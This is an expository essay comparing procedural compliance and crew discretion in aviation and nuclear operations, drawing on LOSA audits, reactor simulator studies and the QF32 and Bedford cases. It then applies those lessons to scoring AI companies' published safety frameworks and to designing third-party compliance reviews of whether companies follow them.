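Pilots would hide their habits from an inspector who could punish them. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999), in *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations*, stress that during an audit, no crew is at risk of punishment for anything an observer sees. Crews can refuse to take part, the records are anonymous, and management and the pilots' association jointly sponsor the audit. Guidance from the US regulator (FAA, 2006) encourages airlines to run these audits but doesn't require them to seek approval or share the results.

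This makes LOSA good for studying an airline but useless for certifying a pilot. It probably still understates how often crews break rules, because they know someone is watching. But even with the observer present, some crews discuss breaking a procedure. They may trust the promise of anonymity, or the habit may be so ordinary that they see nothing to hide.

### Whether crews who break rules make more mistakes

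By 2013 the LOSA archive held more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, reports an analysis by James Klinect, whose organisation collects the data. Observers recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of flights. The most common departures included skipping altitude callouts, running checklists from memory and continuing a landing when the rules required the crew to abandon it.

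| Intentional departures on the flight | Average number of unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 |

Each group faced about the same number of threats, so the crews who broke rules don't seem to have had harder flights. Breaking a rule may remove a safeguard and let other mistakes through. Alternatively, careless crews may both break more rules and make more mistakes, in which case forcing them to obey the rules might not make them more careful.

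Some of the link may also come from how observers code intent. They can't ask pilots, so they infer intent from what they see and hear. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, the observer records a single intentional departure. A crew that makes many mistakes is therefore more likely to have an intentional one on its record. Observers who notice more errors of both kinds would also strengthen the link.

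Cord and Powell (2024), in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, found intentional departures on 40% of 700 observed flights in the US military's Air Mobility Command. They suggest treating these departures as a sign of a flawed process instead of asking only why crews ignore the standards. That makes most sense when many crews depart from the same step. If a few crews account for most of the departures, the crews are a likelier cause. A Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) can show which steps crews skip, but its anonymity makes it hard to find out whether the same pilots keep skipping them.

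### 899 deviations on 60 flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports a smaller study that recorded much more detail. Berman, an airline pilot and experienced LOSA observer, watched 60 flights at three airlines and tried to write down every deviation from written procedure, however minor. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 194 were in the use of checklists, 391 in monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot, and 314 in primary tasks such as setting up systems and controlling speed.

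Crews had a very large number of chances to deviate from procedure. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and a pilot could get each of them wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities. They avoid the word "error" where they can, because some deviations may have been appropriate.

An auditor with a list of required steps would have missed some of the most revealing deviations. On many checklists, pilots are meant to set the switches from memory and then read the list to confirm the settings. On 48 occasions, they instead set each switch as they read its item, so they completed the checklist without using it to verify earlier work. In other cases, a pilot gave the correct response without looking at the instrument. Both kinds of deviation might have sounded like perfect compliance on a voice recording,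 and together they made up nearly half of all checklist deviations.

In a sample of about half the flights, 89% of deviations had no visible consequence, 9% led to an undesired aircraft state and 2% led to further deviations. Monitoring pilots made the "1,000 feet to go" callout late or not at all 140 times, for example, but the autopilot levelled the aircraft anyway. The callout matters only when someone has entered the wrong altitude.

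The safeguards worked less well than the airlines probably assumed. Crews caught and corrected, or at least discussed, only 18% of deviations. The figure was 35% for primary tasks, 14% for checklists and 6% for monitoring. When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations and first officers caught 12.1%. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations, or noticed them and decided not to correct the captain. Dismukes and Berman recommend encouraging first officers to speak up.

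In the Helios Airways crash of 2005, several weak checks failed together. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the cabin pressure control on manual. The pilots missed it in their preflight procedures and on the checklists before engine start and after takeoff. They misread the warning that followed and passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died. As far as anyone can tell, the pilots never decided to depart from procedure, so a stricter attitude to deliberate rule-breaking would not have saved them.

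The 60 flights give a much better picture of what crews do than of how often they do it. There was only one observer, so nobody could measure how reliably he noticed deviations. He used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they looked at an instrument. He didn't try to separate deliberate departures from lapses because he usually couldn't tell them apart.

### Rating a pilot's judgement

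Counting deviations measures adherence more than skill. European regulators also wanted airlines to assess skills such as teamwork and decision making, and several research institutes developed a system called NOTECHS, short for "non-technical skills". Instructors rate each pilot from very poor to very good in four categories: co-operation, leadership and management, situation awareness, and decision making. They can also give an overall pass or fail, and a pilot fails if his behaviour endangered the flight or could have.

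O'Connor, Hörmann and colleagues (2002), in *Developing a method for evaluating CRM skills*, tested the system on 105 instructors from 14 airlines. After three hours of training, the instructors watched eight short scenes filmed in a Boeing 757 simulator. In one, the captain carries on to London after an engine fire, against the first officer's good advice. The researchers measured agreement with an index called rwg:

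rwg = 1 − (variance of the raters' scores / variance expected from random scores)

Random scores on a five-point scale have a variance of 2. The average rwg was about 0.76, so the instructors' scores had a variance of about 0.48 and a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. That is fairly good agreement after a morning's training, but "poor" and "acceptable" are only one point apart.

The rwg index is also less informative than an ICC about whether a scale can distinguish between pilots. If every instructor gave every pilot a 3, rwg would be 1 even though the ratings would not show which pilots were better. Working pilots, like fully trained surgeons, would be harder to tell apart than these actors, who deliberately performed at very different levels.

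On average, 83% of instructors gave the captain the same pass or fail grade as a panel of experts, and 84% did so for the first officer. But instructors agreed almost completely on five scenes and very little on the others. In one scene with little agreement, a captain talks his first officer into landing with an illegally strong tailwind. The experts failed the captain and passed the first officer, but 46% of the instructors failed the first officer too. Instructors had to judge how hard the first officer should have pushed back without making the situation worse, which the rules don't specify.

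Training captains from British Airways and Lufthansa rated the same videos in two separate groups, and their verdicts differed in 3 of 16 cases, partly because the two airlines had different standard procedures. A judgement of skill can therefore depend on which procedures the assessor has in mind. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2014), in *Good reasons for high variance (low interrater reliability) in performance assessment*, argue that assessors who disagree about a pilot may have good reasons. If so, an airline should ask them to explain a disagreement before averaging their scores.

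No one has used this experiment to show that pilots with higher ratings are safer. LOSA offers some indirect support, since crews with poor or marginal ratings for monitoring were twice as likely to mismanage errors or end up in an undesired state. But the same observer typically rated the monitoring and recorded the errors, so seeing a crew get into trouble may have lowered the rating.

### Emergencies that the procedures did not cover

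Nuclear power stations rely on written procedures even more than airlines do. When a reactor shuts down in an emergency, the operators have to work through the emergency procedures step by step. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators misunderstood what was wrong with the reactor. US plants then rewrote these procedures around symptoms such as pressure and temperature, so that crews could respond safely before they knew the cause. If the procedures were good enough, a crew that could follow them might not need to understand the accident at all.

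Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested this idea in training simulators at two plants. Up to 11 crews at each plant faced two emergencies, and the researchers analysed video of 38 cases. In one emergency, water leaked from the reactor's cooling system into a connected system. In the other, the plant lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor while a relief valve leaked.

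The crews repeatedly faced problems that the procedures didn't solve. At one plant, the procedure included a step to find and isolate the leak but didn't explain how. The other plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but the written instructions for moving between procedures did not always lead to it. Most crews searched for the leak with diagrams and alarm printouts, and meanwhile continued through the official steps because they also needed to reach the procedure for cooling the reactor down.

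In one version of the second emergency, following every step would have made things worse. Once the crews had restored the water supply, the rules required them to return to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have cut off the water again. According to the procedures' background document, this could happen, and operators were to use their judgement. Most crews rightly skipped those steps, though an auditor scoring them against the written list would have marked them down.

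Judgement also failed in the same scenario. Another step called for starting a safety system that pumps water into the reactor. Crews had to decide whether pressure and temperature were falling because of the cooling they had started or because of a fault. Two crews decided not to start the system because they attributed the fall to the cooling, which was plausible but wrong, as the relief valve was leaking.

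Other crews used too little discretion. A caution in the procedures allowed them to start the safety system early if conditions "degraded". Most didn't recognise that the choice was theirs and waited for a criterion with more explicit instructions. In every scenario at least one crew, or roughly 10%, had difficulty identifying and handling the problem.

Roth and colleagues conclude that crews need to work out what is happening and plan a response even when they have detailed procedures. They designed the scenarios to be demanding, so the study doesn't show how often real emergencies go beyond what the procedures cover.

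Later experiments at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway support the same point with a better-controlled comparison. In an international study of methods for predicting operator error, 14 crews each faced two versions of a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water escape into the steam system. In the simple version, 13 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator within the researchers' limit of 20 minutes. In the harder version, another fault removed the radiation readings that normally identify a burst tube, and only 7 of the 14 crews did so within 25 minutes.

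The researchers then tested the crews with a leaking relief valve. Seven crews had a control panel that correctly showed the valve as open, and all of them shut off the leak within five minutes. The other seven had a panel that wrongly showed it as closed, and none of them did. The researchers chose the time limits themselves, and a real reactor might have survived a longer delay. But all the crews had the same training and procedures, so the difference came from what they could work out from the panel.

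### Two models of rules

People who manage safety disagree about what a rule is for. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and found two models. In the first, experts at the top of an organisation write fixed rules that limit what workers may do. These rules are supposed to cover everything, and managers treat violations as bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, rules are local and changeable, and the experts are the workers who use them, whose competence lies largely in adapting the rules to situations more varied than any document can describe.

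Each model is based on an assumption about who knows best. The people who write a procedure have had months to think and can draw on accidents the operator has never heard of, but the operator knows what state the plant is in today. Most of the reactor crews who skipped the harmful steps did know better than the procedure, while the two crews who left the safety system off wrongly believed they did.

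Suppose a plant faces 1,000 emergencies and its procedure is wrong for 50 of them. Crews who are free to depart from the procedure notice the problem in 40 of the 50. In the other 950 emergencies, where the procedure is right, they mistakenly depart from it 10% of the time. Discretion then prevents 40 failures and causes 95. If crews mistakenly depart only 2% of the time, it causes 19. The two effects balance at about 4%, if every failure is equally bad. When a procedure is usually right, the case for discretion depends heavily on how often crews depart from it by mistake, so an organisation should measure that rate before it tells its experts to use their judgement.

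Hale and Borys try to draw lessons from both models. They make monitoring and adapting rules central to safety management, so a rule stays in force while the organisation keeps checking whether it still fits the work. This goes further than letting therapists adapt a manual to each patient, because it also changes the rule for everyone else.

### How departures become normal

The strongest argument for strict compliance is that people learn the wrong lesson from departures that do no harm. On 4% of LOSA flights, the aircraft made an unstable approach, coming in to land at the wrong speed, too steeply or off course. The usual rule is to break off such an approach and try again, but crews did so in only 3% of cases. They continued to an uneventful landing in 87%, and in the remaining 10% they landed long, short or well off the centre of the runway. A pilot who always continued would have a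 58% chance of five uneventful landings in a row. After five such landings, the pilot might well believe that the rule is too cautious.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had expected no damage to these seals, but found some after early flights. Because the shuttle had come back safely, they analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, and each safe return made it easier to accept more.

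Vaughan found that the managers in her case had largely followed NASA's procedures for reviewing risk, though the case is often told as a story about rule-breaking. But their idea of acceptable damage had shifted, so the programme could have scored well on a compliance audit while the danger grew.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), former US Army officer Scott Snook calls the gradual separation of local practice from written rules "practical drift". He describes how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The written plan kept other aircraft out of the area until fighters had searched it, but the helicopters had long been flying in first. They also used the wrong electronic identification code there. Each unit's habits suited its own work, but they became lethal when the units met and the fighter pilots assumed that everyone was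 still following the plan.

Drift can also happen within a single crew. In 2014 a Gulfstream jet failed to take off at Bedford, Massachusetts, ran off the end of the runway and burned, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had left on a lock that holds the controls still while the aircraft is parked. The procedure required them to move the controls through their full range before takeoff, which would have revealed that the lock was on. US investigators found that the pilots had not done a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs in that aircraft, all without consequence.

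### Judging a particular departure

Forbidding every departure from procedure would have harmed the reactor crews, but allowing departures in general would have protected the Bedford pilots' habit. Someone judging a departure can ask whether the procedure's assumptions held, whether the crew stated the departure aloud, whether they could have reversed it, and whether anyone reviewed it afterwards. No study has validated these questions as a test, but they separate the known cases fairly well.

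Qantas flight 32 is a useful case because the crew mostly followed the procedures. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013), the summary of the official Australian investigation, reports that on 4 November 2010, soon after the aircraft left Singapore, one of its four engines broke apart and sent debris through the left wing. The damage affected the electrical, hydraulic and other systems, and the aircraft's monitoring computer began to display a long series of faults, each with its own procedure.

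The five pilots in the cockpit considered returning at once, climbing or holding, and chose to hold near Singapore, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response*. They then spent 50 minutes working through the computer's messages. But the captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said they refused to follow one instruction, to correct an imbalance by moving fuel from the undamaged right wing into the left.

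A procedure for balancing fuel assumes that the tanks and pipes are intact, and the crew had good evidence that they weren't. The second officer had gone into the cabin to look at the wing, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that he saw a trail of leaking fuel about half a metre wide. NDTV (2010) adds that another Qantas pilot, travelling as a passenger, showed him the leak on video from a tail camera. Moving fuel into that wing could have meant pumping it overboard. At Bedford, by contrast, every assumption behind the control check held, and the pilots had no reason to rule out that the lock was on.

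The Qantas crew also discussed what they were doing, which gave four other pilots a chance to object. Discussion within the cockpit isn't always enough. In a case Klinect describes, air traffic control told a Boeing 777 crew to keep 160 knots on approach. The captain told his first officer to ignore this so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet. That is a sensible aim, and airlines with few unstable approaches often set the same target. But the crew selected 126 knots and never told the controller, who was presumably relying on 160 to keep other aircraft at a safe distance. The captain could have had his stable approach by radioing that he was unable to comply.

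A crew can't announce a departure from procedure if they don't know they are making it. Before another flight that the ATSB investigated, an engineer directed a fuel transfer from memory, and nobody closed a valve that the written procedure required them to close. In the air the fuel became unbalanced. The pilots concluded that they had a leak, shut down an engine and diverted to Kalgoorlie in Western Australia. They landed safely, and inspectors found no leak. Reading the steps from the page would probably have prevented the imbalance and the diversion.

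A crew can act with less certainty that a departure is right if they can undo it. The Qantas pilots could have moved the fuel later if the imbalance had become dangerous, but they couldn't have recovered fuel that had poured out of the wing, so declining the step kept more of their options open than following it. Waiting did have a drawback, because the aircraft was still leaking while it circled. The Bedford pilots could have corrected their omission at any moment before takeoff and for several seconds during it. Investigators calculated that the aircraft could still have stopped on the paved surface when one of the pilots first said that the lock was on, but they tried to release the lock instead.

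Reviewers have to establish the crew's reasons, or they will end up judging the decision by its outcome. People praise the Qantas pilots partly because everyone survived, but the same decision about the fuel would have been equally reasonable if other, undetectable damage had caused a crash. The investigation took 966 days and produced a 305-page report, but QF32.aero's *ATSB Final Report on QF32* (2013) criticises it for covering what the pilots did and not why or how. The website promotes the captain's book and recommends it for the rest, so it has an interest in finding a gap. Still, a list of actions would not show whether a crew had thought about the leak or overlooked the instruction.

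Few departures lead to a national investigation, so airlines have to review the ordinary ones themselves. Klinect recommends a board of mostly working pilots, because the managers who usually receive LOSA data are too busy with the latest crisis. Airlines with very few unstable approaches also ask the pilots who fly one what happened. If reviewers conclude that a crew was right to depart from procedure, the airline should rewrite the procedure so that the next crew can follow it. If they conclude that the crew was wrong but landed safely, the airline should tell its other pilots, who may have been equally lucky and come to believe that the departure was safe.

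## Scoring AI safety frameworks from published documents

An airline can put an observer in the cockpit, but outsiders judging an AI company usually have only what it publishes. They naturally start with its safety framework. They can check what the text covers and how precisely, but they can't see how carefully the staff tested a model or what executives said before its release.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

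At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 companies that had kept the pledge. They did the study for the non-profit SaferAI and revised it in March 2026.

The 65 criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing risk, and governance. Most of them adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% for a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 25% for limited information. It gets 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for excellent coverage and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard.

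One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team worked through disagreements until few were left. Because the reviewers started from existing scores, the procedure doesn't show how closely independent raters would have agreed. But the team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check the basis for any of them.

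### From one sentence to a total

One criterion is whether the company clearly states its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for each kind of danger. Describing a scenario is enough, and the company doesn't have to give numbers.

Meta scored 75% because it describes the outcomes it must prevent for each kind of danger, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50% because it gives figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks) but doesn't state how much risk of losing control of an AI system it would tolerate. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

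The weights then determine how much this mark matters. The criterion makes up a third of the score for defining a tolerance, which makes up 80% of the score for setting one. That makes up 35% of the second group, and the group makes up 25% of the total:

1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.023

The criterion is therefore worth 2.3% of the total. Meta's mark adds about 1.75 points to its overall score, and Google DeepMind's adds about 0.2. The difference of about 1.5 points is larger than Meta's overall lead of about one point, so Google DeepMind would have ranked higher if both had received the same mark for this criterion.

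Two harder criteria require probabilities, and no company scored above 10% on either. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it doesn't state how likely such harm would have to be for it to hold back a model, so a reader can't tell whether it would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance or only one in a million.

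### What the companies scored

The table shows the five highest-scoring companies and the lowest. The last row is for an imaginary company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 companies published for each criterion.

| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Setting and measuring limits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
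| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The imaginary company would have Amazon's description of its security measures, OpenAI's safety advisory group and Anthropic's testing schedule, among other things. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by copying one another. However, companies outside the five leading developers have the highest scores on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

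The gap between the median and the best provisions is widest in governance, probably because companies can borrow risk committees and auditors from banking or aviation. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Even the best provisions for finding kinds of danger that a company hadn't already listed are weak. Nine companies scored 0% on this, and the other three scored 10% or less. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

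G42's third place needs some caution. The study discloses that SaferAI, which designed the scoring criteria, helped the company, based in the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework. A framework written with that help is likely to match the criteria closely, though the marks may well be fair, since anyone can check the quotations. G42 scored 90% for having a management risk committee, while no other company scored above 25%. Without G42, the figure of 54% would be only about 1.5 points lower.

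Anthropic's 34% is out of date because the researchers scored version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced it on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification was that the risk depends on what every leading developer does. The old policy had scored 50% for its commitment to halt development. A zero on that criterion would lower Anthropic's overall score by 1.6 points, more than its lead over OpenAI, but other parts of the new policy might score higher.

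### "May consider"

A company loses marks in the SaferAI study for writing "we may consider" instead of "we will". A company that promises only to consider something can hardly break its promise, so a compliance review would have nothing to check.

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened the wording. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but in August it wrote "we may notify". Google DeepMind had written that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" as staff tested the model and revised their understanding of the threats. It changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". These changes may not reflect what the companies do internally, but neither company gave a clear reason for them, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something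 or lowered their standards. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long explanation when it dropped its pause commitment.

The case for discretion is reasonable. Nobody knows which safeguards will work on models that don't exist yet, and a rigid rule could force a company to do something useless or harmful, as the emergency procedures did to some of the reactor crews. But those crews had no commercial reason to skip a step, whereas executives who decide whether a model is safe enough often have a strong interest in releasing it. Discretion is therefore easier to trust when someone independent can object. Few of the frameworks provide for this. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without its safety advisory group.

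Some companies also judge their own risk by what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. If two companies with this rule released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would uniquely enable the scenario, so neither company would have to act. The argument for such clauses is that a company with fixed limits could lose ground to careless rivals without making anyone safer. That may be true, but if every company reasons this way, the accepted level of risk can rise gradually, much as the shuttle engineers accepted more damage after each safe return.

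### Why a high score can hide a bad process

The percentage depends heavily on the standard used. In an earlier assessment of company safety policies, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%, compared with 34% and 18% from SaferAI. The companies' documents had changed in the meantime, but the standards were also very different. Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, because it measures a young industry against the kind of assurance that older industries took decades to develop. A score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic has a third of the safeguards it needs. Comparisons between companies on the same scale are more informative, if the scores differ by more than a point or two.

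The study's most important limitation is that it records whether a company describes a process without assessing the quality of that process. A company could earn marks for defining a threshold but set it too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It could also commit to outside audits but choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems.

A framework's mark for one testing provision can reveal little about the rest of its testing. Naver scored 90% for how often it would test its models, which is every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but 0% for showing that its tests would draw out as much of a model's ability as a determined attacker could. OpenAI had the opposite result, with 90% for its methods and 0% for a testing schedule. Both provisions matter because tests are not much use if they miss a dangerous ability or come too late.

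A company may also do more or less than it writes down. It would score too low if it had strong internal safeguards but a thin document, and too high if it had an impressive document that nobody followed. The researchers can't tell from the text which is true. They based the criteria on practices they think companies ought to publish, so they treat an omission as a failing in itself. That is reasonable if the framework exists to let outsiders hold the company to account, which is increasingly how laws in Europe and California treat it. A vague document is less of a problem if the framework exists mainly to help staff develop their methods.

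### Asking a panel of experts instead

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies much more on expert judgement. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, but only four indicators concern safety frameworks. The others cover topics such as how models perform on safety benchmarks, whether outsiders can test them before release, how the company treats whistleblowers, and whether it supplies the military. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered.

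Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and averaged the results across the six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

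An expert who is free to choose the weights can fail a company for one fatal flaw, even if a checklist would give it a passing average. But outsiders can't work out what produced a grade, and they can't see whether the experts agreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A grade for safety frameworks also doesn't always describe a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework for SaferAI's researchers to score, but each received a D- in that domain, largely because of the Chinese regulations they work under.

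The two assessments rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders, mostly because the index covers much more than each company's safety framework. Google DeepMind scored far higher than Meta on information sharing (B- to D+) and current harms (C to D-), neither of which affects a SaferAI score. Stelling and colleagues also explain that Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording.

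But scope can't be the whole explanation. For the safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators but had its own experts do the grading, and they still put Google DeepMind slightly ahead, with a C to Meta's C-. The experts may have weighed the same provisions differently, and they also had newer evidence, including later versions of the frameworks. Either difference could have reversed SaferAI's result, which was almost a tie.

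### Whether the framework would work

The most important question is whether a framework would keep the risk acceptable if the company followed it. An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), put this question first. It suggested grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to guide the graders. Two of the criteria concern effectiveness: whether evidence supports the company's choice of thresholds and safeguards, and whether the framework would still work if some of them failed. Three concern how likely the company is to adhere to the framework, and two concern how well outsiders can check.

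They didn't grade any companies, and they expected graders to disagree because qualities such as robustness are hard to measure. They also saw a danger in simple averages. A framework with an F for both effectiveness criteria and an A for everything else "would not be praiseworthy", since the company would be carefully following a plan that doesn't work. They suggested multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance instead, so that a very low score for one would greatly lower the overall score.

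SaferAI's total is a weighted average, so good governance can make up for weak thresholds. It includes one criterion close to effectiveness, which is whether the company shows that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below its tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion, with 50%, and no other company scored above 25%. Readers who care about soundness would learn more from these scores than from the overall ranking.

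Scores for published frameworks assess only part of the protocol's quality, and they don't measure whether the company follows the protocol or applies it well. Psychotherapy researchers can test a treatment manual by randomly assigning patients to it, but nobody can run a comparable trial of a plan to prevent rare catastrophes. The case for a framework therefore has to rest on the company's reasoning and on tests of the framework's parts, such as whether a safeguard stops the attacks it was built to stop.

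## Reviewing whether an AI company follows its safety framework

Someone has to look inside a company to find out whether it follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an outsider could do this. In a compliance review, an independent reviewer checks whether the company does what its framework says, which is equivalent to scoring adherence. In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough to limit the risk, so this review covers both the soundness of the protocol and the skill of the people applying it.

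Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on reviewing AI companies' compliance, so they borrowed methods from industries such as finance and nuclear power. They expect reviews to improve compliance partly because employees tend to perform better when they know an audit is coming. That is plausible, but the research they cite for it doesn't come from AI companies.

### Choosing a reviewer and the evidence

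The large accounting firms know how to review compliance and protect secrets, but they know little about the most capable AI models. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues suggest hiring one of each.

Either reviewer may be too lenient, because the company pays for the review and can hire someone else next year. The company could choose a reviewer that sells it nothing else, as they recommend, but this might rule out the organisations that already test its models, and few others have the expertise.

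The reviewer also needs evidence, which they sort into four kinds. Suppose a framework promises a test for biological weapons knowledge before every release.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What the reviewer might learn about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, public reports | Which manager is responsible for it |
| Procedural | Internal reports, written processes, approval emails | That staff reported a result before the release |
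| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, watching people work | That the team had only two days to do it |
| Technical | System logs, test results, the reviewer's own tests | That they tested an earlier version of the model |

A reviewer who saw only the first two kinds of document would probably conclude that the company had kept its promise. Those documents have the same weakness as the checklist forms that Ontario's hospitals filled in about themselves, because company staff write them.

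Giving a reviewer better evidence also means showing them more of the company's secrets. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A company can reduce the security risk by recording which files the reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive ones on its premises.

Employees may also hold back information because they fear retaliation or own shares that would gain value if the model came out on time. Private interviews and whistleblower protections should help, much as the promise of anonymity helps observers see how pilots normally fly.

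### Turning a promise into a checklist

A reviewer can grade a vague promise as written, but two reviewers might easily disagree. For example, Anthropic said in 2025 that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions about a model. A company can instead translate each promise into controls, specific measures that someone can verify. It could also grade the maturity of its processes, but Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review.

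To write controls, the company first states an objective, which is a result that must hold for it to keep its promise. It then lists the measures meant to produce that result, and the reviewer tests a random selection of them. The selection needs to be fairly large. If a company has 60 controls and has neglected six of them, a reviewer who tests ten has a 32% chance of finding nothing wrong. Testing 25 reduces that chance to 3%.

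Homewood and colleagues give a mock example. The objective is that a model's safety case stays accurate after release. The reviewer answers yes or no to five controls:

- Two members of the team have the job of monitoring the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting users' feedback.
- The company reviews its threat model, its account of how the AI model could cause harm, every quarter.
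- Staff meet to check the safety case after each release.

A company can get five yeses and still fail to meet the objective. Suppose the safety case depends on a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The company appoints two monitors, though both spend most of their time on the next model. Staff hold the meeting after the release in February and review the threat model in March. In April, engineers find the filter is slowing the service for a large customer, so they switch it off for that customer. Nothing has broken, so the on-call engineer doesn't escalate the change, and the customer doesn't complain about a faster service. When the reviewer arrives in May, every control is in place, but the safety case has been wrong since the engineers switched off the filter a month earlier.

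Filters can stay off for much longer than that. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. A reviewer who checks only for monitors and meetings could easily miss such a gap, whether or not it broke a rule in Anthropic's policy.

The reviewer would do better to test directly whether the safety case is still accurate. She could pick ten of its factual claims at random and check each one. If one claim is that the filter runs on every conversation, she should be able to verify it in the system logs. This approach requires technical evidence, which companies are most reluctant to share. It would also avoid faulting a company that skipped a quarterly review but kept its safety case accurate in some other way.

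### What to publish and what a failure should trigger

A company can keep the whole review secret, announce only that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the secrets removed. The nuclear industry's international association keeps its review results confidential, although a power plant may say that it was reviewed. Outsiders learn very little from such an announcement, since the plant or company may have failed the review. Publishing the overall result would be a reasonable minimum. If there is a summary, the reviewer should write it, because the company would be tempted to leave out the worst findings.

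The company must also decide whether a failure to comply delays anything, such as a model release. Homewood and colleagues describe three options: no delay, a delay until the company complies in key areas, or a delay until it complies everywhere. Even their most demanding proposal requires compliance only in key areas. This is sensible, since a missing meeting note shouldn't hold up a release for weeks. But they also let the company act only on the findings it agrees with, which could make the delay optional in practice. The company should at least name the key areas before the review starts, and these should include the tests that determine whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold.

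They suggest a review every 12 months, but a company may release several models in that time. A review before each major release would be harder to schedule, and executives would resent the delay. However, staff tend to behave better when a review is due, and their care matters most just before a release.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these promises legal force. Fortune (2026) reports that companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for making a statement that violates the law, or for failing to publish a required document, report an incident as required, or follow its own framework.

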